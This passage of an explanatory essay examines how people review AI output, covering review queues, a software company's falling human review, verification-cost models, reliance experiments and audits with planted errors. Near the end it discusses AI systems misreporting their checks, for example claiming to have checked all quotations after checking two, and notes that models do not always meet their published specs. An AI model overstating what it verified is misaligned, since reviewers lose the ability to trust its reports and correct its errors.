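| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If people and the AI made mistakes independently, a person who always knew which of the two to believe would be right about 95% of the time on the birds and 88% on the hotel reviews. The people working with the AI came close to that on the birds but fell far short on the hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject better are also better at deciding when to trust themselves, which seems right. Someone who can recognize a heron has a reason to overrule a program that calls it a stork. But when someone is nearly guessing about hotel reviews and the AI is right much more often, overruling it whenever they disagree would introduce more errors than it corrected.

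A reviewer can be useful without being more accurate than the system overall. The physicians in the dermatology study were much less accurate than CORA, yet they kept 31 right answers on questions CORA got wrong. They knew more than CORA on those questions, but they couldn't tell which questions those were reliably enough to make up for the right answers they rejected. Similarly, the philosopher has an excellent reason to overrule a chatbot's objection if she knows her theory never made the claim under attack, but knowing a lot of philosophy is not enough by itself.

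Reviewers may also have information that nobody gave the system. A physician who examines a patient may notice something missing from the notes, and a manager may know that a supplier is about to close. Participants in Merali's experiment and the dermatology study had little such information, because the written task contained most of the relevant facts. Experiments with written cases may therefore underestimate what people contribute in ordinary work, but a good estimate would require experiments that give reviewers this kind of information and measure how well they use it.

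Reviewers can also lose some of their advantage in knowledge as they come to rely on the system. Sánchez describes a study of doctors who had begun to use AI routinely to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in only 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. Something else may have changed between the two periods, but a doctor who finds fewer adenomas alone is less able to notice when the AI misses one.

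If the documentary maker was in the room and heard the aeroplane, she has a clear advantage over her editing software in judging the engineer's seven-second silence. She should overrule the software on that cut, even if it generally chooses shots better than she does. She has no such advantage in checking whether every caption matches the speech, and if she rewrites the captions from memory, she will probably introduce mistakes.

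## What happens when output grows faster than review?

A reviewer can use knowledge the system lacks only on the outputs she has time to examine. When AI multiplies the outputs, she can let them pile up, look at each one less carefully, or let some through unread. The best evidence of what people do comes from software companies, which record who wrote, reviewed and merged each change. At one company, people commented on a much smaller share of changes, and the obvious signs of trouble did not increase. Either the missing comments weren't needed, or their absence did damage that those signs don't show.

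### Why the queue grows before the reviewer is full

Suppose one person reviews an AI system's summaries and can get through ten a day on average. The summaries arrive at random, most reviews are short and a few are long, and she takes the summaries in order. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from a summary's arrival to the end of its review is

1 / (*μ* − *λ*) days,

where *μ* is the number she can review per day and *λ* is the number that arrive.

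| Arrivals per day | Share of her time spent reviewing | Average time in the system | Average number in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | Half a day | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 10 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

When arrivals rise 19%, from 8 to 9.5 summaries a day, the average wait becomes four times as long. On quiet days the reviewer runs out of summaries to check, and she can't save the spare time for a busy day. Ten arrivals a day would take all her working time, so she could never fully make up for the time lost on quiet days. If the queue started empty, the backlog would average about 56 summaries after 250 working days, or about 500 with twelve arrivals a day.

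The reviewer could clear the backlog by spending half as long on each summary. She could then check twenty a day, and with twelve arriving each day, the average wait would be an eighth of a day. People would notice that the backlog had gone, but they wouldn't see the extra mistakes she missed until those mistakes caused trouble.

The philosopher can avoid this by asking for only as many objections as she can read. Reviewers in a company have less control, because other people decide how much work to send them.

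### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They consider the gains an upper bound rather than an industry average, because the company was keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools.

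Developers began using AI in different months, so He et al. compared the change in each developer's output with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. This method is called staggered difference-in-differences. If a developer's pull requests rose by 30% while those colleagues' rose by 10%, the estimated effect of AI would be an increase of about 18%, because 1.30 / 1.10 is about 1.18.

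Output rose by roughly 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept rising with further use. The main estimate is that by April 2026, AI had raised a typical user's output by 46%. Total output per active developer roughly doubled, from 21 pull requests a month to 44. The size of AI's contribution is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and stricter methods gave smaller average effects. Reviewers had to deal with all the extra pull requests, whatever the cause.

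The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, overtaking human review within months of the announcement. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, these figures imply roughly the following:

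| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests that people commented on grew about as fast as the number of reviewers, and the median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout. Nearly all of the additional pull requests therefore went through either approved without comment or with no human review, and the number with no human review grew about ninefold.

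Careful review also became slower. Before the increase, nine in ten pull requests that received comments were finished within about 63 hours of the first saved change. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked at 66 hours and then fell because more of them bypassed careful review, much as in the queue example.

### Was the lost review needed?

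If reviewers had been stopping many serious faults, more changes should have gone wrong once they stopped commenting. He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, declined slightly. They also checked whether developers had to repair their own AI-written changes soon afterwards. Within a week of merging one, developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same project, but also more likely to open a new feature there, by almost the same amount. They seemed to be doing more work of both kinds, not repairs in particular.

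These results partly support the view that the lost review was unnecessary. Many of the old comments may have been about minor issues. The AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch, or developers may have sensibly skipped review for safe changes. Reviewers can also read a change carefully and approve it without comment. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, which matters because a company could safely drop the AI reviewers only if the faults were never there.

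However, a revert happens only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo it instead of patching it. Confusing or duplicated code rarely leads to a revert. METR's maintainers rejected many AI-written changes that had passed their tests, some for poor style. Faults of that kind could build up for years without causing a revert.

Even serious faults might hardly affect the revert rate. As an invented example, suppose a company merges 10,000 changes a month without comments, careful review would have found a serious fault in 2% of them, and a tenth of those faults lead to a revert. The company would have 200 more serious faults a month but only 20 more reverts, which would raise the revert rate by 0.2 percentage points.

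One result fits the more worrying view. At the level of AI use in April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. Some of those fixes may have repaired faults in new AI-written code, but others may have cleared old bugs that nobody had had time to fix. The study had no records to distinguish the two.

The flat revert rate is therefore fairly good evidence against a sudden rise in breakages, but poor evidence about slower or less visible problems. The company could learn much more by having experienced engineers thoroughly review two random samples of changes that nobody commented on, one from before the announcement and one from after.

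Open-source projects may be moving in the opposite direction. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that over half of the AI-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written ones. But the person who asked an AI agent for a change is often the only one who examines it. If that person counts as an independent reviewer, AI-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones; if not, they get less. Agarwal and colleagues consider either choice defensible, so a figure for "human review" means little unless it specifies who counts as a reviewer.

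### How much of the extra work reaches anyone

Pull requests are only an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, all the way to published releases. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. With all three, output compared with the earlier level was:

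| Measure | Multiple of earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

AI systems tend to write wordier code, which probably inflates the first figure. That can't explain why the gain continues to shrink after commits.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human work. The two are poor substitutes, so a large increase in one does little without more of the other. If the earlier stage grows by a factor *A* and human work stays the same, their fitted values imply that the next stage grows by a factor of

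(0.75 / *A*³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

Even if *A* were infinite, this would come to only 1.59. Applying the formula at each of the five stages from files to releases leaves an increase of about 9%. In this model, a tool that only wrote code could never raise releases by more than that, however fast it was. Autocomplete raised releases by a measured 10%, but this does not test the model independently, because the researchers fitted the model to the autocomplete data. Agents that work alongside the developer raised releases by 20%, apparently because they also help with later stages. The limit may therefore rise as AI takes over more of the process.

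A count of releases also doesn't measure how much each one contains. A team that publishes an update every month may keep to that schedule while putting twice as much in each update. The shrinking figures are consistent with a human bottleneck, but they don't show that review is the cause.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, offer more direct evidence from the records of 718 firms, which cover about 300 million events such as code changes, completed tasks and meetings. After firms adopted AI agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Completed tasks and projects did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Some of the extra output at these firms seems to have been held up in review, whereas the company that He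 and colleagues studied let most of it through with little or no comment.

Work can also pass review and still find no users. The number of new applications in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet Demirer and colleagues found no increase in the total use of new applications during their first three months in Apple's store, Google's Android store or the Chrome extension store. The share of new Apple applications with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The additional applications may be poor, or people may have no more time to discover and try new ones. If the problem is people's time, better review before release would do little to increase use.

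Outside software, the evidence comes mostly from people's own estimates. The Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 workers by an institute sponsored by the AI company Glean. The workers reported saving about 11 hours a week with AI and spending more than six hours checking its output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. If the 11 hours don't already account for that work, it cancels more than half of the saving.

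Such estimates can be badly wrong. In METR's 2025 trial, which Liang summarizes, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on a random selection of the tasks. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is mainly of historical interest. METR's 2026 follow-up could not provide a reliable update because developers refused to work without AI. The gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured is still a reason to prefer records to surveys.

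### If checking is the limit

In February 2026, Catalini and colleagues published an economic model of why output outgrows review. It has two main costs. The cost to automate is what it takes to have an AI system do a task, and it falls quickly as computing and stored knowledge grow. The cost to verify is what it takes a person to establish that the system did the task properly, and it falls slowly because people have limited time and sometimes have to wait years for results. Catalini and colleagues call the difference between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check the "measurability gap". Their model divides work into four zones:

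| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

As automation gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. Tasks in the right-hand column then enter the runaway risk zone, where a firm may profit by using work that nobody has checked.

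Suppose an AI system writes a safety report for $2. The report is worth $500 to the firm if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, and 5% of such reports are wrong. A thorough check costs $200 and catches every error. A wrong report that gets through does $5,000 of damage, of which the firm pays only $500. Without checks, the firm earns $448 per report on average. With them, it earns $273, so it skips them. Once the damage to other people is included, an unchecked report is worth only $223 on average, so checking would be better overall. If the firm had to pay for all the damage, it would check.

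Catalini and colleagues derive these results from assumptions and have not measured the two costs. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* repeats one of the figures they use, a rise in coding systems' accuracy on SWE-bench from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year. That is evidence about what AI can do, but not about how much effort a person needs to check the result. The median reviewer in the study by He and colleagues commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the surge, which fits the idea of a nearly fixed capacity. But those reviewers might have reviewed more if the company had given them time for it.

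The weakest part of the model is its assumption that verification will keep requiring a lot of human work. Proof assistants and better screening by models, as in the study by Nie and colleagues, have already greatly reduced the work needed for some checking. Catalini and colleagues themselves recommend investing in better verification, so they don't think the amount of work is fixed. They also warn that when one AI checks another, both may make the same mistakes. Whether the gap between output and review widens depends on how fast reliable checking improves, which is likely to differ a lot between fields such as mathematics and business strategy.

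### If deciding what to make is the limit

Liang's *The Novelty Bottleneck*, from March 2026, reaches a different conclusion about what would happen if checking became free. It treats a task as a series of *E* decisions. The AI system can guess most of them from what it already knows, but a share *ν* are novel, meaning that it can't reliably guess what the person wants. Total human effort is then

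*H* = (*ν* + *c*ᵥ + *c*ₑ + *c*ₛ) × *E*,

where the three *c* terms are the effort per decision of checking the output, correcting errors and splitting the task into manageable pieces.

Suppose a documentary scene involves 500 decisions, and the editing system can't infer what the documentary maker wants for 10% of them. If she needs a minute to explain each of those, she spends 50 minutes explaining. If checking takes three seconds per decision, she spends another 25 minutes checking all 500. A perfect automatic checker would save her those 25 minutes, but she would still have to explain the 50 decisions, because her explanations determine what the checker should look for. Writing the checker means specifying what she wants, just as using Lean requires mathematicians to state their theorems correctly.

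Liang concludes that human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task as long as any fixed share of the decisions is novel, though better AI makes that proportion smaller. This follows from five assumptions, and Liang admits that the derivation is "essentially bookkeeping". The paper's simulations use the same assumptions, so they show what the model implies but can't confirm the model.

The model's assumptions are that decisions are roughly independent, that each is either novel or routine, that checking requires a person to inspect the output, that the person knows what they want, and that the system doesn't learn during the task. Real work often violates these assumptions in ways that save effort. An instruction such as "never show the children's faces" settles hundreds of decisions at once. A system that remembers ten corrections may not need an eleventh, and Liang thinks this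 kind of learning is the most likely reason for the model to fail.

People who don't know what they want create more work than the basic model includes. Liang imagines someone who gives an AI system $10,000 and asks for an application that earns $100,000 a year. The request is incomplete, even though its success is easy to check. The customer may object to an application that is legally dubious or likely to collapse after six months, but may not realize this until the system proposes one, and each objection adds to the specification.

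Human effort that grows in proportion to the length of a task can still become very small if the system is reliable enough. Liang considers a system that gets each step right 99% of the time, and a person who checks in whenever the chance of an error-free run would otherwise fall below 80%. The person must check in every 22 steps. At 99.9%, the person must check in only every 223 steps, about a tenth as often.

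Which model is right affects whether a manager should hire more reviewers. Adding competent reviewers should raise finished output if checking is the limit, but if the limit is deciding what to make, they will sit waiting while the people who know what the customer wants write instructions. Chen and Stratton measured longer reviews, which is evidence that checking can hold up a firm. The claims that checking must remain the limit, and that effort on specification must keep pace with the size of the task, still rest on argument.

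### Who will review the work in ten years?

Firms can add reviewers only if people keep acquiring the necessary skill. Catalini and colleagues argue that people build expertise through routine work, such as writing simple programs or preparing first drafts. In what they call the "missing junior loop", firms hire fewer beginners if AI does that work, and later have fewer experts just as there is more output to check.

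The argument holds only if beginners are losing the work and don't acquire the same skill in another way. On the first condition, Murray reports that research cited by Catalini and colleagues found that employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by around 16%. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of AI agents on employment and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total workforce. Both results may be right, since a firm can hire fewer beginners while keeping its total workforce steady.

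He and colleagues found that AI raised output by 27% among ordinary engineers and 42% among senior ones, though the difference could easily be chance. These figures don't show what the less senior engineers could do without AI, or whether they could spot a fault in somebody else's code. The Los Angeles Times gives the example of Robin, a junior engineer who submitted thousands of lines of AI-written code before going to bed, which would look productive if measured by lines. The code was broken, and a senior engineer who was already behind schedule had to fix it while Robin struggled to explain what it did. In one survey, 41% of workers said they sometimes delivered AI-generated work they couldn't explain.

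The bowel examination study that Sánchez describes measured performance without AI, but its doctors were already trained, so it is evidence that skills can fade, not that beginners fail to acquire them. To test the missing junior loop properly, researchers would assign beginners at random to train with or without AI for months, then have both groups work alone and look for faults in finished work. They should also compare different ways of using AI, because a trainee who asks it to explain a mistake may learn more than one who asks it to fix the mistake.

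AI could even speed up training. Catalini suggests that people can use it to practise, and MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) says this might compress years of experience into months. That is plausible for skills with quick, reliable feedback. A trainee editor could practise on a hundred simulated interviews, but she would still need someone who can judge whether her cuts were fair to the speaker.

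Code review also trains people, because beginners learn from comments on their work and reviewers learn how the software fits together. At the company He and colleagues studied, people were still writing plenty of comments in 2026, but by then AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests. A beginner who only passes a comment on to an AI agent may not learn much from it.

A shortage of experts would also take a long time to appear. Suppose a company has 100 expert reviewers, loses 5% of them each year, and replaces them with five people who have each trained for five years. If it halves its intake of trainees today, it will still have 100 experts in five years, because the people already in training will keep qualifying. The number then falls to about 89 by year ten and 73 by year twenty. If the company waits until it is short of reviewers to hire more trainees, the first of them will take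 another five years to qualify.

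## How should the work be divided between people and the system?

Organizations need to be selective about what they ask experts to review, because experts take years to train. For each task, a person can do the work alone, check what an AI system produces, or use the output unchecked. The best choice depends on how often the system is right, how long a check takes, and how much harm a missed mistake would do.

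### When a draft saves time

Suppose the philosopher needs a two-page summary of how other philosophers have answered an objection. Writing it herself would take 120 minutes. If a chatbot drafts it, the expected cost in minutes is

drafting time + checking time + (1 − *p*) × [(1 − *m*) × repair time + *m* × cost of a missed error],

where *p* is the chance that the draft is usable and *m* is the chance that she misses the problem in a bad draft. Let's say that she spends 5 minutes getting the draft and 40 checking it, that 70% of drafts are usable, and that she misses one bad draft in five. A bad draft takes 90 minutes to repair, and an error that gets into her paper costs her 600 minutes of rewriting later. The total is

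5 + 40 + 0.3 × (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 600) = 102.6 minutes.

She saves about 17 minutes. If checking took 57.4 minutes instead of 40, the saving would disappear, and one awkward footnote could easily take up the difference. Other changes matter more:

| Change to the example | Expected cost in minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 103 |
| Only half of the drafts are usable | 141 |
| A missed error costs 1,200 minutes | 139 |
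| She doesn't check the draft | 185 |
| She also spoils one usable draft in ten, at a cost of 600 minutes each time | 145 |
| 95% of drafts are usable, and she checks them | 55 |
| 95% of drafts are usable, and she doesn't check them | 35 |

A longer check may be worthwhile if it finds more errors. In the original example, an extra minute of checking reduces the total time if it lowers *m* by more than about two-thirds of a percentage point. If 17.4 extra minutes cut *m* from 20% to 5%, the total would fall to about 97 minutes.

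The comparison slightly favors working alone because it leaves out the mistakes she might make when she writes the summary herself. If she has a 5% chance of making the same 600-minute error, doing the work alone takes 150 minutes on average.

### Deciding what to ask for

A person who settles the purpose and the criteria first will have fewer useless drafts to check. The chatbot team that Szymanski and colleagues observed first wrote its grading criteria from online guides to good practice, but found them too generic. It then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two teaching experts, using about nine hours of expert time. One developer guessed that the experts' help could raise the standard from six out of ten to nine.

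The experts also compared the chatbot's answers with an automated judge's scores. Where they disagreed with the judge, they clarified the wording of the criteria or adjusted the scales. They might not have noticed these problems with the criteria without seeing real outputs, so it makes sense to try the criteria on a few outputs and revise them. The criteria should then stay fixed while people choose among the remaining candidates, because someone who already likes one candidate may otherwise change them to suit it.

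The system can help by asking about the purpose. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says a model should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of a question. If someone wants help with a Valentine's card for her husband, the model should ask what kind of card she wants, because a generic card would hardly help. If someone asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume they mean the city in New York and mention the assumption. Editing an interview is more like writing the card. A question about what the scene is for takes seconds to answer and could save the documentary maker from watching five unsuitable cuts.

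The philosopher should also limit how many drafts she requests, because reading three at 40 minutes each would take as long as writing the summary herself. If a draft is bad, she would still do better to spend 90 minutes repairing it than to request a new one, which would take another 102.6 minutes on average. The new draft may take even longer than that average, because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same problems.

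Several candidates are more useful if they differ in ways that matter. The philosopher could ask for three objections that each attack a different premise, and the documentary maker could ask for one cut about the engineer's grief and another about the brakes. Comparing those cuts might also help her decide what she wants. But if an exact checker can pick out the good candidates, it makes sense to generate many, as researchers did with programs and test suites.

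Exact checks should come before human review, because they take little effort and leave the reviewer with fewer bad drafts. If a program that looks up every reference removes half of the philosopher's bad drafts and none of the good ones, about 82% of the remaining drafts are usable, and her expected time falls from 103 minutes to about 80. The remaining errors may be harder to see, but even if she misses 40% of them instead of 20%, her expected time is about 98 minutes, which is still less than without the program.

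### Giving reviewers the source material

A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the most important point. The reviewer therefore also needs the source, preferably arranged so she doesn't have to search all of it. For each claim, the philosopher could ask for the page and sentence that support it. The documentary maker could ask for a link from each line of the cut to the original recording, with a minute of footage on either side. She could also ask for a list of relevant passages that the cut leaves out, such as one where the speaker takes back his main claim ten minutes later.

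*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) proposes a more ambitious version for scientific papers. Authors have to turn a network of claims, evidence and assumptions into continuous prose, and every reviewer then has to reconstruct it. Ma wants authors to publish the network alongside the paper as a "blueprint", a diagram whose arrows show which evidence supports which claim. A reviewer can examine one claim and its support without reading the whole paper, and can attach a counterargument for the author to answer.

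Software can check some of the structure. For example, it can flag a claim that the author marked as supported but that has no arrow leading to it. It can't check whether the evidence is good, so Ma treats these flags as warnings and leaves the judgment to the reviewer.

Some arguments are hard to divide up. Ma's own argument is that science's filters have weakened because papers used to take a lot of work to produce, now take little, and have not become comparably easier to check. None of these premises supports the conclusion alone, so three separate arrows would be misleading. The blueprint instead joins them in a "synthesis" box that explains how they work together. But authors can use such a box to hide a weak step that they should have spelled out.

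The author makes the blueprint once, and it may save time for every reader who checks the paper. If it takes three hours to make and saves each reader half an hour, six readers together save as much time as the author spent. A blueprint would therefore suit an influential paper better than one that only three referees ever check. An AI system could prepare the blueprint in less time, but somebody would then have to check that it matches the author's argument.

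Ma acknowledges that the saving is a hypothesis nobody has fully tested, and suggests measuring how long blueprints take to write and whether reviewers find more errors with them. Journals might also require blueprints from authors without making reviewers' work much easier. The proposal addresses whether evidence supports a claim, not whether the claim is new or important, so a blueprint wouldn't reveal that somebody had answered the philosopher's objection forty years ago.

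### When an explanation helps

People often ask an AI system to explain its answer, but an explanation may simply make the answer more convincing. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. In five studies, 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system. How often they accepted wrong advice depended on how hard the maze and the explanation were and how much money was at stake. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that some earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations partly because the explanations did not make checking much easier.

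*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews earlier research and similarly argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. A route drawn through a maze does this, because anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. A list of the factors that influenced a medical prediction usually doesn't, because the doctor still can't tell whether the prediction is right. Fok and Weld think most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever explanation the system gives.

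*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people. Explanations from a language model made people rely more on its answers, both right and wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the system also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. But as the dermatology study showed, sources are much less useful if the reader misjudges what they show.

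The philosopher should therefore ask for explanations that she can check. She has nothing to look up if the system tells her, "This objection is powerful because it exposes a deep tension in your view." But if it tells her, "This objection denies your claim on page 4 that blame requires an alternative," she can turn to page 4, where she may find that she made no such claim.

### Forming a view before seeing the ranking

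Once the philosopher has seen which objection the chatbot ranks first, she may find reasons to agree with it. She can reduce this risk by writing down her own first choice beforehand. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting an AI system's advice. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so an organization that chooses designs by user satisfaction might drop a useful safeguard.

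People who record their own view first may still abandon it when they are right. The physicians in the dermatology study answered first and still gave up about a third of the correct answers that the system contradicted. In the 2026 diagnosis trial, AI helped physicians whether they consulted it before or after forming an opinion, so the benefit of answering first may depend on the task.

These records also let an organization work out how often reviewers corrected the system and how often they replaced a right answer with a wrong one, if it later learns which answers were right. It can't tell these two cases apart if it stores only the final answers.

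The extra step makes sense for a ranking but not for every task. The philosopher can pick a favourite from five objections soon after reading them. Writing her own two-page summary before looking at the chatbot's would take the two hours she was trying to save.

### Matching review to the stakes

In an opinion piece, Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation's *The Verification Shift* (2026), Matthias Fahn and Jie Gong recommend sending scarce expertise to outputs where errors would cost most. That is a reasonable starting point, but an organization should also consider how often errors occur and whether a reviewer would find them. In the cost comparison, a check is worth its time if it takes less than

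(1 − *p*) × (1 − *m*) × (cost of a missed error − repair time).

Checking the philosopher's summary would save about 122 minutes on average, so it is well worth the 40 minutes it takes. Suppose a second document has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but a missed error would lose 6,000 minutes. With the same repair time and the same chance of missing an error, a check would save about 47 minutes on average, so it would still be worth doing. A reviewer with time for only one document should check the first, even though a missed error in the second would lose ten times as much time.

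Averages are a poor guide when a mistake could do permanent harm. A film-maker can replace a video on her own website if someone finds an unfair cut, but she can't take back a television broadcast. She should therefore review the broadcast version more carefully, even if both versions are equally likely to contain a mistake. For safety decisions, it may be better to require a review every time than to treat a possible death as equivalent to some number of minutes of rework.

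Reviewers also need a reason to look carefully. Fahn and Gong warn that people rewarded mainly for speed will tend to approve whatever they receive, and they want organizations to hold reviewers accountable for errors that surface later. But if an organization punishes every missed error and never notices needless corrections, reviewers could protect themselves by changing or rejecting good work. Their record should therefore include both kinds of mistake.

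### Finding out what review misses

An organization needs estimates of *p* and *m* to apply the cost formula. To learn about the outputs nobody reviewed, it can have good reviewers thoroughly examine a random sample of them. If a sample of 60 contains no serious faults, the organization can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the unreviewed outputs have one. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, it would need a sample of about 300 with no serious faults. The sample must be random, because choosing outputs that look suspicious would make the estimate too high, and choosing ones a manager is proud of would make it too low.

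Even a small audit can be valuable when the alternative is no check. The team that Szymanski and colleagues observed had collected over 130 conversations between teaching experts and a simulated teacher. To get more training material, the team expanded these into 1,000 synthetic conversations, but it was short of time and did not evaluate those directly. Experts could have read 60 of them and perhaps noticed a recurring fault before the team trained its chatbot on all 1,000.

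Audits estimate how much bad work gets through, but they don't show whether a particular reviewer is missing errors or simply receives few of them. An organization can find out by planting known errors in the documents she reviews. If she finds 15 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of *m* is 25%, although the true figure could plausibly be from 11% to 47%. If she also found 6 real errors in the same documents, and real errors are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, the documents probably contained about 8 real errors, of which about 2 remain.

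The planted errors need to resemble the system's real mistakes, because a reviewer who catches every misspelled name may still miss an argument based on a misread source. Someone also has to remove the planted errors afterwards. Reviewers should know in general that the organization uses them.

Planted errors may also help reviewers stay alert. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching cluttered images for particular objects missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading a legal summary is a different task, but if the same thing happens there, *m* will rise as the system makes fewer mistakes. An estimate of *m* from last year's system would then be too low for this year's reviewers.

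### When to leave a good output alone

In the philosopher's example, checking is worthwhile until about 90% of the drafts are usable. If she would lose 6,000 minutes to a missed error instead of 600, checking is worthwhile until about 99% are usable. Below those levels she should read each draft, but she doesn't have to rewrite it.

Reviewers often have good reason to accept an output they would have written differently. Merali's experiment and the dermatology study showed that people using a strong system can end up with worse answers than the system gives alone. A reviewer should be especially reluctant to make changes when the system has outperformed people like her on similar work and she has no information it lacked.

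She can guard against needless changes by requiring a reason that someone else could check, such as that the summary contradicts the article or breaks one of the agreed criteria. "I would have put it differently" is a weaker reason, but it is a good one if the text will appear under her name and she wants it in her own voice.

An organization can test whether its reviewers' edits help by saving the original and edited versions of 50 outputs and asking another expert to choose the better version in each pair, without knowing which was edited. If the expert prefers the original in 33 or more pairs, the result is unlikely to be due to chance, and the edits are probably making the work worse. The organization should then consider limiting reviewers to factual corrections on that kind of task, and repeat the test when it changes the system or the reviewers.

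### What the system should report about its checks

A system can make review easier by reporting what it has checked and what it hasn't. Suppose the documentary maker asks an editing system to choose among her five cuts. It could report that it compared every line with the transcript and found no misquotations. If it worked from still frames and a transcript, it should add that it had no audio and so can't judge the engineer's silence. It could also explain that it ranked the second cut first because that cut keeps the speaker's retraction, but would put the fourth first if the scene had to be short. She could then skip checking the quotations, listen to the silence herself and decide how much the length matters.

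Two leading developers ask for much of this in published documents. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It says Claude should acknowledge uncertainty and express no more or less confidence than it has. Claude should also avoid creating false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. If it does only part of a task, it should say so instead of implying that the result is its best work. Under these rules, "I checked the quotations" would be misleading if Claude had checked only the first two.

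Anthropic also distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides understand don't directly express the speaker's views. If someone asks Claude to brainstorm or find counterarguments, it isn't lying when it offers points it doesn't accept. So the chatbot may not endorse any of the five objections it gave the philosopher, and she would need to ask separately for its honest assessment.

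OpenAI wants its models to be forthright about their knowledge, confidence and actions, and to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. It ranks responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking discourages both bluffing and needless hedging. But it doesn't set the minimum probability of being right at which a model should answer, which depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

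In one of OpenAI's examples, each line of a poem must have 9 or 13 syllables. A model that isn't sure it has succeeded should say that it tried and that the user may want to double-check. That is more honest than handing over the poem without comment, but the user still has to count every line. The model would help more by naming the lines it is unsure about, or by counting the syllables with a program first. OpenAI does encourage models to use tools to become more certain before they answer.

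By default, OpenAI also wants models to express uncertainty in ordinary language, such as "I think", and to give percentages only when asked. This is sensible in conversation, but a reviewer with fifty outputs may need to decide which ten to read first. She could ask for the probability that each output is correct and check a sample of these estimates against experts' verdicts. If only half of the outputs that the system rated 90% likely to be correct are correct, she should not use its estimates to decide what to skip.

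### Whether systems report their checks honestly

Published intentions don't show how models behave, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its document. OpenAI has tested its models against its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short prompts covering 225 parts of the spec. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%.

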